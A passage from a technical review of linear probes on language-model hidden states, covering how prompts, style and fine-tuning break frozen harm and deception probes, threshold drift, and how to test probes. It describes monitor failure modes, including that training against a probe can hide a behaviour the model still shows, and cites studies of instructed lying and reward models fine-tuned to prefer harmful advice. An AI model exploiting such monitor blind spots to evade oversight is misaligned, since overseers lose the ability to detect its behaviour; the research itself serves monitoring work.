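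The team tried to fix this by including opposite-day prompts in the training data, with labels that still marked the factual answers. The resulting probe ranked answers correctly with or without the opposite-day instruction, but it failed again in longer conversations. In one, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's scores for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. On questions about the subject of the conversation, the probe now scored the false answers above the true ones.

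The reversal appeared in the first layers where a probe could decode factuality, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted in later layers. It therefore isn't limited to the last few layers, where a model prepares its answer. Replaying a script written by a model other than Gemma had a similar effect, but a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker one. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adapting to a role suggested by the conversation.

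A few control questions can therefore be misleading. A researcher who checked the probe on general science halfway through the conversation would find that it still worked and might then trust it on the questions for which it had reversed. The control questions have to cover the subject that the prompt might affect.

Context could break a frozen probe by rotating the direction it was trained to read. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) defines a statement's truth vector as the difference between a model's hidden states when it supports the statement and when it refutes it. The paper measures how much added context changes this vector's angle, θ, and relative length, r. According to Jayabahu's summary of the paper, context rotates and rescales the truth direction instead of destroying it.

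A frozen probe that points along the original vector would see the two sides separated by

r × cos θ

times the original distance. If context makes the vector 20% longer but turns it by 60 degrees, the separation falls to 0.6 of its former size. Beyond 90 degrees, it becomes negative and the probe ranks the answers backwards, even though the full separation is as large as before. Refitting would find the new direction if most statements turned in a similar way. If each turned differently, one direction might not work for all of them.

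### Writing style

Changing a prompt's style can also make a probe fail, even if the task stays the same and the model isn't asked to play a role. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters under eight changes of style. The AUROCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style changed. According to Jayabahu, performance fell to chance for the 27-billion-parameter model.

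Kumar then added stylistic variation to the training data. The new probes reached average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on unseen styles, so the information was still linearly decodable after a change of style. The original probes had failed because their training data were too narrow. The training data, not model size, also explained why probes on larger models had looked more fragile.

For comparisons across prompts, this means that the researcher should vary the style before freezing the probe, instead of refitting it after each change.

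### When a fixed direction can be compared across prompts

First, the intended label must sometimes differ from the alternatives a probe could follow. For a truth probe, these include the prescribed answer, the answer token and compliance with the prompt. If the training data don't separate them, the test data must, and the researcher needs to know the correct labels for at least some of the cases where they differ. Good performance on ordinary examples, such as ally trials, isn't enough.

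The frozen direction must also still work under the new prompt. It helps to compare it with a refitted probe on test cases that separate the possible labels:

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cases correctly | Ranks cases correctly | The old direction still works under the new prompt |
| Fails or reverses | Ranks cases correctly | The information is still decodable, but along another direction, or the old probe followed another label |
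| Ranks cases correctly | Fails or reverses | The refitted probe followed another label, or had too little data |
| Fails or reverses | Fails or reverses | Neither fit found a usable direction, which doesn't show that the information is absent |

Even in the first case, only the ranking is safe to compare across prompts. A prompt can raise or lower every score without changing what the model favours, so a difference in average score needs separate evidence to show that preferences changed. One source of evidence is the scores on neutral questions about the same subject, which should not change.

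These requirements are harder to meet for preferences than for truth. The true bit stays the same when a model is instructed to lie, so researchers can label the lying trials correctly and add them to the training data. The label for a choice probe is the model's own choice, which the instruction may change. Suppose a model normally prefers maths problems to poems and is then instructed to choose poems. If researchers label these trials with the new choices, they assume that the instruction changed the model's preference, and if they keep the old labels, they assume that it didn't. Either way, they have assumed an answer to the question they were using the probe to investigate.

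Researchers can use instructions that don't determine the choice, as Gilg and colleagues did with the maths problem about cheese. The model's choices can then differ from a simple reading of the instruction, so a probe that predicts them must be detecting more than which task the prompt names. Researchers can also keep the original choices as labels, freeze the probe, and collect further choices if its ranking changes, rather than treating the change as a measurement of a new preference.

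## Does a probe stay valid after the model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning can change both the hidden states that a frozen probe reads and the model's stated answers. A gap that appears after fine-tuning may therefore reflect a real change in the model, or the probe may just no longer work on it.

### Shifts and rotations

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every hidden state. The new score of each case is

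w · (h + δ) + b = s + w · δ

Every score moves by w · δ, so the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the same, but the threshold doesn't move. If a harm probe flags 1% of benign prompts and the benign scores follow a bell curve, its threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average. The probe will then flag 3.4% of benign prompts if w · δ is half a standard deviation, and 9.2% if it is a full standard deviation. A negative shift would reduce false alarms, but the probe would miss more harmful prompts.

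Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that separates the two classes. Tsatsos works out the effect for the simplest case, in which the classes form round clouds of the same size. If the class averages are d′ standard deviations apart and the separating direction rotates away from the probe's direction by an angle t, the distance between the averages along the probe's direction shrinks to d′ cos t. The spread stays the same because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction.

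To convert d′ into an AUROC, take a random positive example and a random negative one. The difference between their scores has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, since the two variances add up. The positive example scores higher whenever this difference is above zero, which gives

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.09. A 30-degree rotation reduces d′ to 87% of that value, or 1.81, and the AUROC to about 0.90.

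| Rotation | Share of the separation kept | AUROC, starting from 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

A rotation of 30 degrees sounds large, but the cosine falls slowly at first, so it costs the probe little.

Fine-tuning may rotate the direction that separates the classes without weakening the probe. Suppose the class averages differ by (2, 0) and the probe measures the first entry. If fine-tuning changes the difference to (2, 1.15), the separating direction turns by 30 degrees, but the probe still measures a difference of 2 and misses only the separation that fine-tuning added. The cosine of the rotation angle gives the share of the new separation that the probe captures, so an increase in the total separation can make up for the rotation.

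### Harm probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos measured the rotation and how much it reduced probe performance for four base models. Each had two successors, a chat model that the base model's developer had instruction-tuned and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the reasoning models by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. Tsatsos fitted a probe on each base model with XSTest prompts and applied it unchanged to both successors.

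The labels record whether a well-behaved model should refuse a request, so the probe detects harmful requests. It does not predict which answer a model favours, and Tsatsos did not measure how the models responded, so the results apply to preference probes only by analogy.

For the rotation, Tsatsos compared the difference-of-means directions between safe and unsafe prompts in each model.

| Base model | AUROC on base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: change in AUROC | Instruction-tuned: rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUROC |
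|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

Fine-tuning caused almost no loss in the probes' performance. On OR-Bench, a set of harmful and harmful-sounding prompts that weren't used to fit the probes, scores changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. These results don't rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the distilled Math-7B model, for example, extends down to −0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the XSTest intervals are too narrow because the rounds of testing shared most of their training data.

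Better separation in the successors explains part of this. A new probe fitted on the distilled 32B model reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.931 for the original probe on the base model. The formula predicts that a rotation of 30.5 degrees would reduce the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.932, almost the same as on the base model. The frozen probe did slightly better, at 0.942. Across the four distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles alone. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that don't affect the probes' scores, but the instruction-tuned models did not show the same pattern.

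Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these control directions in the same way, from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How" or is longer than the median. In every model, the direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction. A 30-degree rotation is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning has changed the particular thing a probe measures.

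A classifier that used only the text of the prompts reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, while the probes ranged from 0.669 to 0.840, and the Llama probe was only 0.03 better than the classifier. A probe that mostly detects wording would probably transfer well simply because fine-tuning doesn't change the words in a prompt. Good transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a stable representation of harm than it first appears.

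The thresholds were much less reliable than the rankings. In the base models, before any fine-tuning, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, because the OR-Bench prompts received lower scores. Distillation then increased false positives. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models.

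### A threshold can fail while the ranking holds

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the threshold of a harm probe so that it flagged 1% of benign prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to updated versions of public models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

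The largest increase came when the probe moved from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version. False alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, and the share of harmful prompts it caught rose from 40% to 79%. An update from one instruction-tuned Mistral model to the next instead reduced the share of harmful prompts caught from 74% to 37%. Neither change was apparent from the AUROC alone.

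Fine-tuning also changed how widely the scores were spread, so a uniform shift does not fully explain these changes. When Shire and Kim adjusted the old benign scores for the new average and standard deviation, they reproduced the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases.

A harm probe's threshold is simple to reset after fine-tuning. False alarms depend only on benign prompts, so the researcher can run a stored set of them through the fine-tuned model and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the result, this brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

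The same kind of shift in a correctness probe's scores would change the number of gaps between the probe and the model's outputs, even if the model gave the same answers.

### When the ranking fails too

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found far more damage to the rankings. The study applied frozen probes to altered versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, varying the update, the layer and what the probe was meant to detect. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left the AUROC below 0.70 in about 14%.

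The results depended heavily on the labels. Across all updates, probes that detect personal information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for probes that detect harmful prompts and 8% for probes that separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. Tsatsos also used XSTest, so Tsatsos's encouraging results may come partly from an unusually stable test.

The choice of prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Duan's harm probes and many of Shire and Kim's used the same dataset, WildGuardMix, with very different results. Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt and were trained on at most about 600 examples. Shire and Kim averaged the hidden states over many tokens and trained each probe on 3,200 examples. Averaging and the larger training set could each make a probe more robust, but neither study tested them separately. Duan also updated the models by training small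 adapters for specific purposes, while Shire and Kim mostly used general releases.

In most of Duan's cases, the fine-tuned model still contained the information. Refitted probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in a sample of 42 cases. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both models, fits a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applies the frozen probe to the result. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which was Duan's threshold for success. This method is risky for studying preferences because, if fine-tuning has changed what the model favours, the map may translate the new preference back into the old one.

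Refitting sometimes recovers less. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on coding tasks reduced a frozen probe's performance from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting probes at each checkpoint recovered only about half of the loss, reaching 0.792. The training method alone is evidently a poor guide to how far the hidden states move, since the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined in a preliminary run had hardly changed, and the AUROC of the frozen probes moved by at most 0.002.

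Directions tied to behaviour may be more fragile than directions that describe a prompt. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that post-training changes the direction that controls refusal, and that a base model's refusal direction has only a limited effect when used to steer the post-trained version. This result concerns steering, so it doesn't contradict the finding that Tsatsos's probes transfer well. Post-training deliberately changes whether a model refuses a harmful request, which is different from whether it recognises one.

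### Belief probes after the beliefs have changed

A frozen probe can lose accuracy because fine-tuning has changed what the model believes. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, fine-tuned models on invented documents to give them particular habits, such as promoting themselves. In one version, they trained the chat model directly. In the other, they trained the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the chat model, a method they call grafting.

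They fitted truth probes on the unmodified chat model, using unrelated factual statements, then tested whether the probes could still separate real entities from fictional and made-up ones. The table gives the AUROC after this first stage of training.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grafted | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Trained directly | 0.65 | 0.82 |

The drop in Qwen could reflect a broken probe or a change in the model's beliefs, since its answers changed too. The unmodified Qwen gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, compared with 55% after direct training and 25% after grafting. If the model has become confused about what exists, a probe that measures its beliefs should separate real from unreal entities less well, because the labels record whether an entity is real, not whether the model thinks so. Testing the frozen probe on facts that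 the fine-tuning should not have affected would help distinguish a broken probe from a changed belief.

In Llama, the outputs changed much more than the probe's ranking. Before direct training, the model gave real entities a probability of being real that was on average 78 percentage points higher than the one it gave made-up entities. After training, the difference was 23 points. This contrast is not enough to conclude that Llama still "knew" the difference internally, because the outputs and the probe were measured differently. The average difference can shrink without affecting the AUROC if made-up entities become more believable but still rank below the real ones. A fair comparison would use the same measure for both.

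The training also made the models' preferences less consistent. Nutter and colleagues fitted utilities to paired choices among 500 items and calculated how far the predicted choices were from a coin toss, on a scale from 0 to 1. Direct training reduced this measure from 0.65 to 0.33 in Qwen and from 0.85 to 0.42 in Llama. Grafting reduced it less, to 0.45 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama. A choice probe would become less accurate on such a model even if the probe's direction were still perfect, because the choices are harder to predict.

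### Training on preferences

Developers often train chat models on replies marked as better or worse. Sinha and colleagues applied six methods for doing this to three small models. They then fitted a new probe at each resulting model's best layer to predict which of two replies the dataset marks as better. Because each probe was new, the probes' AUROCs don't show whether a probe fitted before the training would still work.

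| Method | Learns from | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 0.851 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning | 0.904 | 0.959 | 0.967 |
| SimPO | Pairs of replies | 0.852 | 0.907 | 0.938 |
| DPO | Pairs of replies | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.908 |
| ORPO | Pairs of replies | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.912 |
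| KTO | Single replies marked good or bad | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.988 |

Sinha and colleagues think that DPO rotates features the model already had, while ORPO weakens them. They used different versions of the preference dataset for different methods, which makes the methods harder to compare. Only KTO used its version, so its high scores may partly reflect easier data, especially as its models did no better than the originals on a benchmark of conversations. DPO and SimPO shared a version, as did PPO and GRPO, so the differences within those pairs are more convincing. ORPO also badly damaged Llama, whose average benchmark score fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so its low AUROC there may reflect a failed training run more than the method itself.

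The best layer sometimes moved a long way. In Llama it was layer 11 before training, 24 after KTO and 25 after ORPO, so a probe frozen at layer 11 might miss the layer where the information has become clearest. *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) traced most of the effect of tuning in a 1B Llama model to the middle layers, but it tested only one pair of models on 80 pairs of replies. Tsatsos found rotation at every layer, so no layer is obviously safe from drift.

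The effect of preference training on a fixed direction is easier to see in reward models, which score replies so that developers can use the scores to train chat models. To build a reward model, developers replace a language model's output weights with a single vector w. The score is w · h, where h is the final-layer activation at the last token. The vector w is therefore a linear probe, except that training can change it along with the rest of the model.

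In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned a Llama-based reward model on 1,000 pairs of replies in which the harmful reply counted as better. They used medical advice in one version and financial advice in another. As a control, they trained a third version on pairs of sound medical replies in which the politer one counted as better. They then tested every version on 799 new pairs of harmful and sound advice.

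| Version | Angle between the two replies' hidden states | Average score, harmful minus sound | Pairs in which the harmful reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6° | −37.1 | 0% |
| Politeness control | 4.0° | −3.0 | 9.5% |
| Harmful advice | 3.5° | +2.6 (medical), +3.6 (financial) | 87.6% (medical), 97.6% (financial) |

These angles compare two replies within one model, so they are not the kind of rotation Tsatsos measured. The vector w turned by less than half a degree in every version, so almost all of the change came from the hidden states. This is the situation with a frozen probe, whose direction stays fixed while the hidden states change.

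Fine-tuning on either harmful or polite data made the hidden states of the two replies nearly parallel, so this compression does not indicate a harmful preference. Only the harmful data reversed the order of the scores. The compression also came before the reversal. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the difference between the two replies' angles to w had already shrunk by 70%, but the model still preferred the sound reply in more than 90% of pairs.

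In the control, the average score difference between the replies shrank twelvefold, while the ranking stayed mostly correct. Such compression could cause a rule that flags only scores below a fixed value to stop flagging anything.

When Puri and Prakash averaged the hidden states over the whole reply, the angle fell only from 28.8 to 22.5 degrees. This fits the suspicion that fine-tuning disrupts probes on a single final token more than probes on an average. The effect also depends on the kind of model. Training an ordinary Llama chat model on the same harmful pairs with DPO widened the angle at the last token from 19 degrees to between 51 and 56.

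### What to recheck after an update

To check whether a frozen probe still ranks examples correctly, the researcher should run labelled examples through the fine-tuned model and compare the probe's AUROC with its value before fine-tuning and with that of a refitted probe. Tsatsos's results show that measuring the angle between the old and new directions cannot replace this test. Training a model against a frozen probe can make the probe stop flagging a behaviour that the model still shows, as happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026).

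The threshold needs checking even if the AUROC hasn't changed. Benign prompts are enough to measure a harm probe's false-alarm rate, but checking a correctness probe requires examples with known answers, or at least a known share of YES answers. If the researcher flags cases by confidence, the spread of the scores needs checking too.

Fine-tuning doesn't change the correct answer to a maths problem, so a correctness probe can keep its old labels. A choice probe's labels are the old model's choices, which fine-tuning may have changed. The researcher therefore has to collect new choices from the fine-tuned model, especially after a change as drastic as the sadist training that Gilg and colleagues gave Qwen. If the frozen probe predicts the old choices better than the new ones, it describes the model before the update, and a gap between its scores and the new answers may only reflect a difference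 between the two versions of the model.

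## How should a probe for such gaps be tested?

Researchers can't directly observe what a language model prefers, so to test a probe for unstated preferences, they need an observable substitute to check the probe's answers against. Their choice of substitute determines what a good score can show.

### Substitutes for the missing answer key

| Substitute | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
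|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The probe separates right answers from wrong ones | Whether the model favours the right answer |
| Repeated choices | The probe predicts what the model usually picks | Whether the model still favours that option in an unusual case |
| Instructed lies | The probe separates these lies from honest answers | Whether it would detect a lie that nobody asked for |
| States planted by the experimenter | The probe finds something known to be there | Whether an ordinary preference leaves a similar trace |

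Repeated choices come closest to measuring a preference. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use two methods to measure how strongly a model favours each answer. For open questions, they sample many responses and count how often each answer comes up. For multiple-choice questions, they show the options in several orders and average each option's logit, so that a habit of picking the letter A mostly cancels out.

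Lies that a model is instructed to tell are easy to label, but the labels may not show that the model intended to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a scenario from the MASK benchmark in which a secret service agent has to hide a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze. A novelist who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool the reader, so a probe that detects no intent to deceive here might be right.

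A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop that identity. Gemini's claim to be Qwen is false, but the model may not represent it as false.

Training a model to lie doesn't solve the problem of labeling deception, because a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned only an automatic response to the name. Labels can be better when a model states its intent to deceive in its written reasoning. But a probe tested only on such cases may fail when a model deceives without writing down its plan.

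### A planted state that the probe and the model both report

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) planted a state in OLMo 3 32B and tested whether a linear probe and the model itself could locate it. The model read nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." The researchers added the same vector to the hidden state at every token of one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also fitted the probe to predict the altered sentence from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

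| Stage of training | Layer where the vector was added | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the probe is clearly right and the model wrong. In the released model, the size of the gap depends heavily on where the researchers add the vector. Someone who tested only layer 6 might have concluded that the model is bad at this task.

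The probe also worked on an untrained network with random initial weights, reaching 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe fitted to shuffled labels. An untrained network has learned nothing, so a successful probe and a wrong output are not enough to show that a model has learned the right answer but doesn't output it.

The comparison favoured the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model saw no examples. A bias towards certain sentence numbers could also have lowered the model's score. The test used the location of a disturbance, which is not a preference. Instructions such as "you adore cheese", which Gilg and colleagues used, are closer to a planted preference, but it is uncertain whether the model adopts it.

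It is equally useful to test a probe when the state is absent, since it should then score at chance. Rubin and colleagues ran some trials with no added vector in a version of their experiment without the question. On the pretrained model, the probe scored 14.3%, which was above chance. They could not explain the excess, so they did not use that comparison to draw conclusions about training.

A planted state also helps interpret a probe that finds nothing. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for hidden traces of the paths a model had not chosen in simple symbolic environments. On 293 pairs of test cases, the probe's paired accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. That result could mean the model doesn't represent the other paths or that the probe is too weak to detect them. Testing the same procedure on a state known to be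 present helps distinguish these two explanations.

Sion also found that identifying the chosen option can reveal the unchosen one by elimination, as in any YES/NO question. Sion therefore built pairs of environments in which the correct target switched but the model's choice and the other cues stayed the same. A probe that relied only on the unchanged cues would be right half the time. The probe scored 52.1%, not significantly above chance.

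### Which score to report

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, but deciding which answers to check also requires a threshold. Accuracy at a threshold tests the ranking and the threshold together. Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much more common, since a probe that never flags anything is 99% accurate if only 1% of answers involve a gap.

A more practical measure is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The researcher sets the cut-off so that the probe flags, say, 1% of cases without a gap, then reports the share of real gaps it flags. The cut-off should come from separate data, and the researcher must recheck it whenever the prompt or model changes.

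To compare the probe with the output case by case, the researcher needs a four-way table. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, fitted probes to predict what a user's request requires: outside information, further processing such as a calculation, or a change to the outside world such as a booking. They also asked the model to give these three labels in words. An answer counted as right only if all three were right. For Llama 3.1 8B on 920 requests, the results were:

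| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Probe wrong | 3.6% | 2.4% |

Overall, the probe was right in 94.0% of the requests and the output in 68.0%. From these accuracies, we can work out only that the probe alone was right more often than the output alone, by 26 percentage points. The output alone could have been right in anywhere from none to 6% of the requests.

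When only one of the probe and the output was right here, it was the probe in 89% of cases. But Liu and colleagues found that on BoolQ and SciQ, only the output was right nearly as often as only the probe was. A disagreement on those datasets therefore gives little reason to believe one over the other.

Choo and colleagues found a large gap between the probe's and the model's scores, but the probe learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model had only definitions and four examples. Most of the gap came from the label for outside information, where the probe scored 97.3% and the model 78.8%. Under this label, facts the model learned in training count as already available, a convention that may be easier to learn from many examples than from a definition.

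The table can also hide disagreements, because with eight possible combinations of labels, the probe and the output can both be wrong and still give different answers. Preferences have no correct answer, so for them the researcher can replace "right" with "matches the model's usual choice".

### Most flags are wrong when gaps are rare

Suppose 1% of a model's answers have a gap, and a probe detects 95% of the gaps with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 answers, the probe correctly flags 95 of the 100 that have a gap and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, are correct.

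In general, if p is the share of answers with a gap, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

p d / (p d + (1 − p) f)

The probe in this example is very good by the usual standards. If the scores with and without a gap form two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. Raising its cut-off gives fewer but more reliable flags:

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Flags per 10,000 answers | Share of flags that are right |
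|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 590 | 16% |
| 1% | 83% | 182 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 68 | 85% |

If half the answers had a gap, as in a balanced test set, 95% of the flags would be correct even at the lowest cut-off. Researchers who report the share of correct flags should therefore calculate it using the rate of gaps they expect in actual use.

Measuring a very low false-alarm rate also requires many clean answers. A probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will produce only about one false alarm in 1,000 clean answers, so a test of that size can barely measure the rate. Even if the test produces no false alarms, it takes about 3,000 clean answers to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

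### Does the hidden state add anything?

Comparing a probe with a classifier trained only on the text can reveal that the probe is detecting wording. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for whether a question concerns events after a model's training cutoff was 98.2% accurate. Text features alone gave 94.0% to 95.2% accuracy, because the year in the question nearly determines the answer.

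Comparing a probe with a text classifier is a harder test if some of the requests have misleading wording. Choo and colleagues wrote such requests, including one about a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live data, but the number is already in the request. On ordinary requests, text classifiers came within about 6 to 12 percentage points of the probes. On the misleading ones, they scored 36% to 39%, against 58% to 62% for the probes. The probes evidently detect more than those classifiers do, although misleading wording also lowered the probes' scores.

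The second comparison should be with the logit margin or another score from the output probabilities, since a probe may do no better than a well-chosen threshold on the margin. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether misleading shortcuts will affect a model's answers to physics questions. The probe beat a text classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, but beat a measure of output uncertainty by only 0.033 (confidence interval −0.074 to 0.141).

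Output scores don't always do so well. In *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a probe for how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question had a balanced accuracy of 0.659, while taking the model's top option gave 0.434. A classifier fitted to the logits of all four options, with the same training data as the probe, reached 0.545, about halfway between the two.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined everything that is visible without hidden states. Their baseline uses the prompt, the answer, its token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. With S for this combined baseline and H for the hidden states, the added value of the hidden states is

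Δ = AUROC(S + H) − AUROC(S)

A probe's AUROC alone is weak evidence of how much the hidden states add to a baseline. In one task, Qwen and Llama had to name the catalogue numbers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and the probe had to predict whether they had invented one. Hidden states alone predicted this well, but adding them to the baseline raised the AUROC by only 0.002 in Qwen and 0.004 in Llama. In Qwen, the catalogue numbers already gave an AUROC of 0.983 without the hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC in Llama by 0.060, but by only 0.039 when the baseline also included the full text of the response.

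### Control tasks and new templates

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in probes that predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. ELMo never saw these labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

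| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one is much better at memorising. This is a good argument for linear probes, though the linear probe's 71.2% shows that it can memorise a lot too.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. They require a word such as "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, and the best strategy for them is pure memorisation. This is a reasonable objection to using selectivity to measure how much grammatical information a model encodes, but control tasks still work as a check for memorisation.

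Random control labels should follow any feature that the probe might be detecting instead of the intended one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen, so they detect more than position.

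For a preference probe, the researcher could create a control task by giving each country or task a random label, then test the probe on new prompts about the same items. But a control task can't reveal every false cue. If all the YES examples in a dataset are longer, a probe can detect length instead of preference and still look highly selective.

Testing on new templates catches probes that depend on the format of the training prompts. Rubin and colleagues found that frozen probes on untrained networks were 20.6% to 28.9% accurate on new sentences with the same numbering. When they removed the numbering, accuracy fell to between 11.1% and 12.2%, which is chance. Removing the numbers also makes the prompt shorter, so the numbering may not fully explain the drop.

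*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) combines several of these checks. Its probe predicts the nationality of the persona a model adopts for academic writing, with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.968, compared with 0.499 for shuffled labels and 0.371 for a classifier using only the text. Probes trained on one family of prompts and tested on another had accuracy above 0.844 in five of six combinations, but 0.589 in the sixth. Testing only one of the successful combinations would have missed this failure.

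### Text the model wrote itself

Many researchers fit probes on text from people or other models. This is convenient because they can use the same text for every model, but the model under study might never have written it. The probe then learns from hidden states produced while the model reads someone else's answer, and may not work on the states that produce the model's own answers.

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. They can be trained by predicting the text before or after a given state. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), predicting how web text continues may require knowing only what came before, whereas the continuation of a model's own text should depend more on what its hidden states represent. Switching from web text to the model's own reasoning raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.274.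 The improvement is modest, and because an oracle is much more complex than a linear probe, the effect on linear probes could be quite different.

The best way to test the probe is to run it on answers the model wrote without being told what to say. A probe trained only on inserted answers may fail this test.

### How 95.2% became 64.7%

Kirin's study of human preferences shows how ordinary mistakes can inflate reported accuracy. The first version reported that a small nonlinear evaluator using a model's hidden states could pick the reply a person had preferred in 95.2% of pairs, but the corrected figure is 64.7%.

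Almost all of the difference came from position bias. The test always presented the preferred reply first, and the evaluator had learned to favour the first reply. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose whichever reply came first, even when the order was reversed.

Kirin had originally checked for such a bias by swapping the replies in 100 pairs. The scores before and after the swap had a correlation of −0.94, which seemed reassuring. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation. With c for the preferred reply and r for the rejected one, the score splits into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on order:

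content = ½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order = ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

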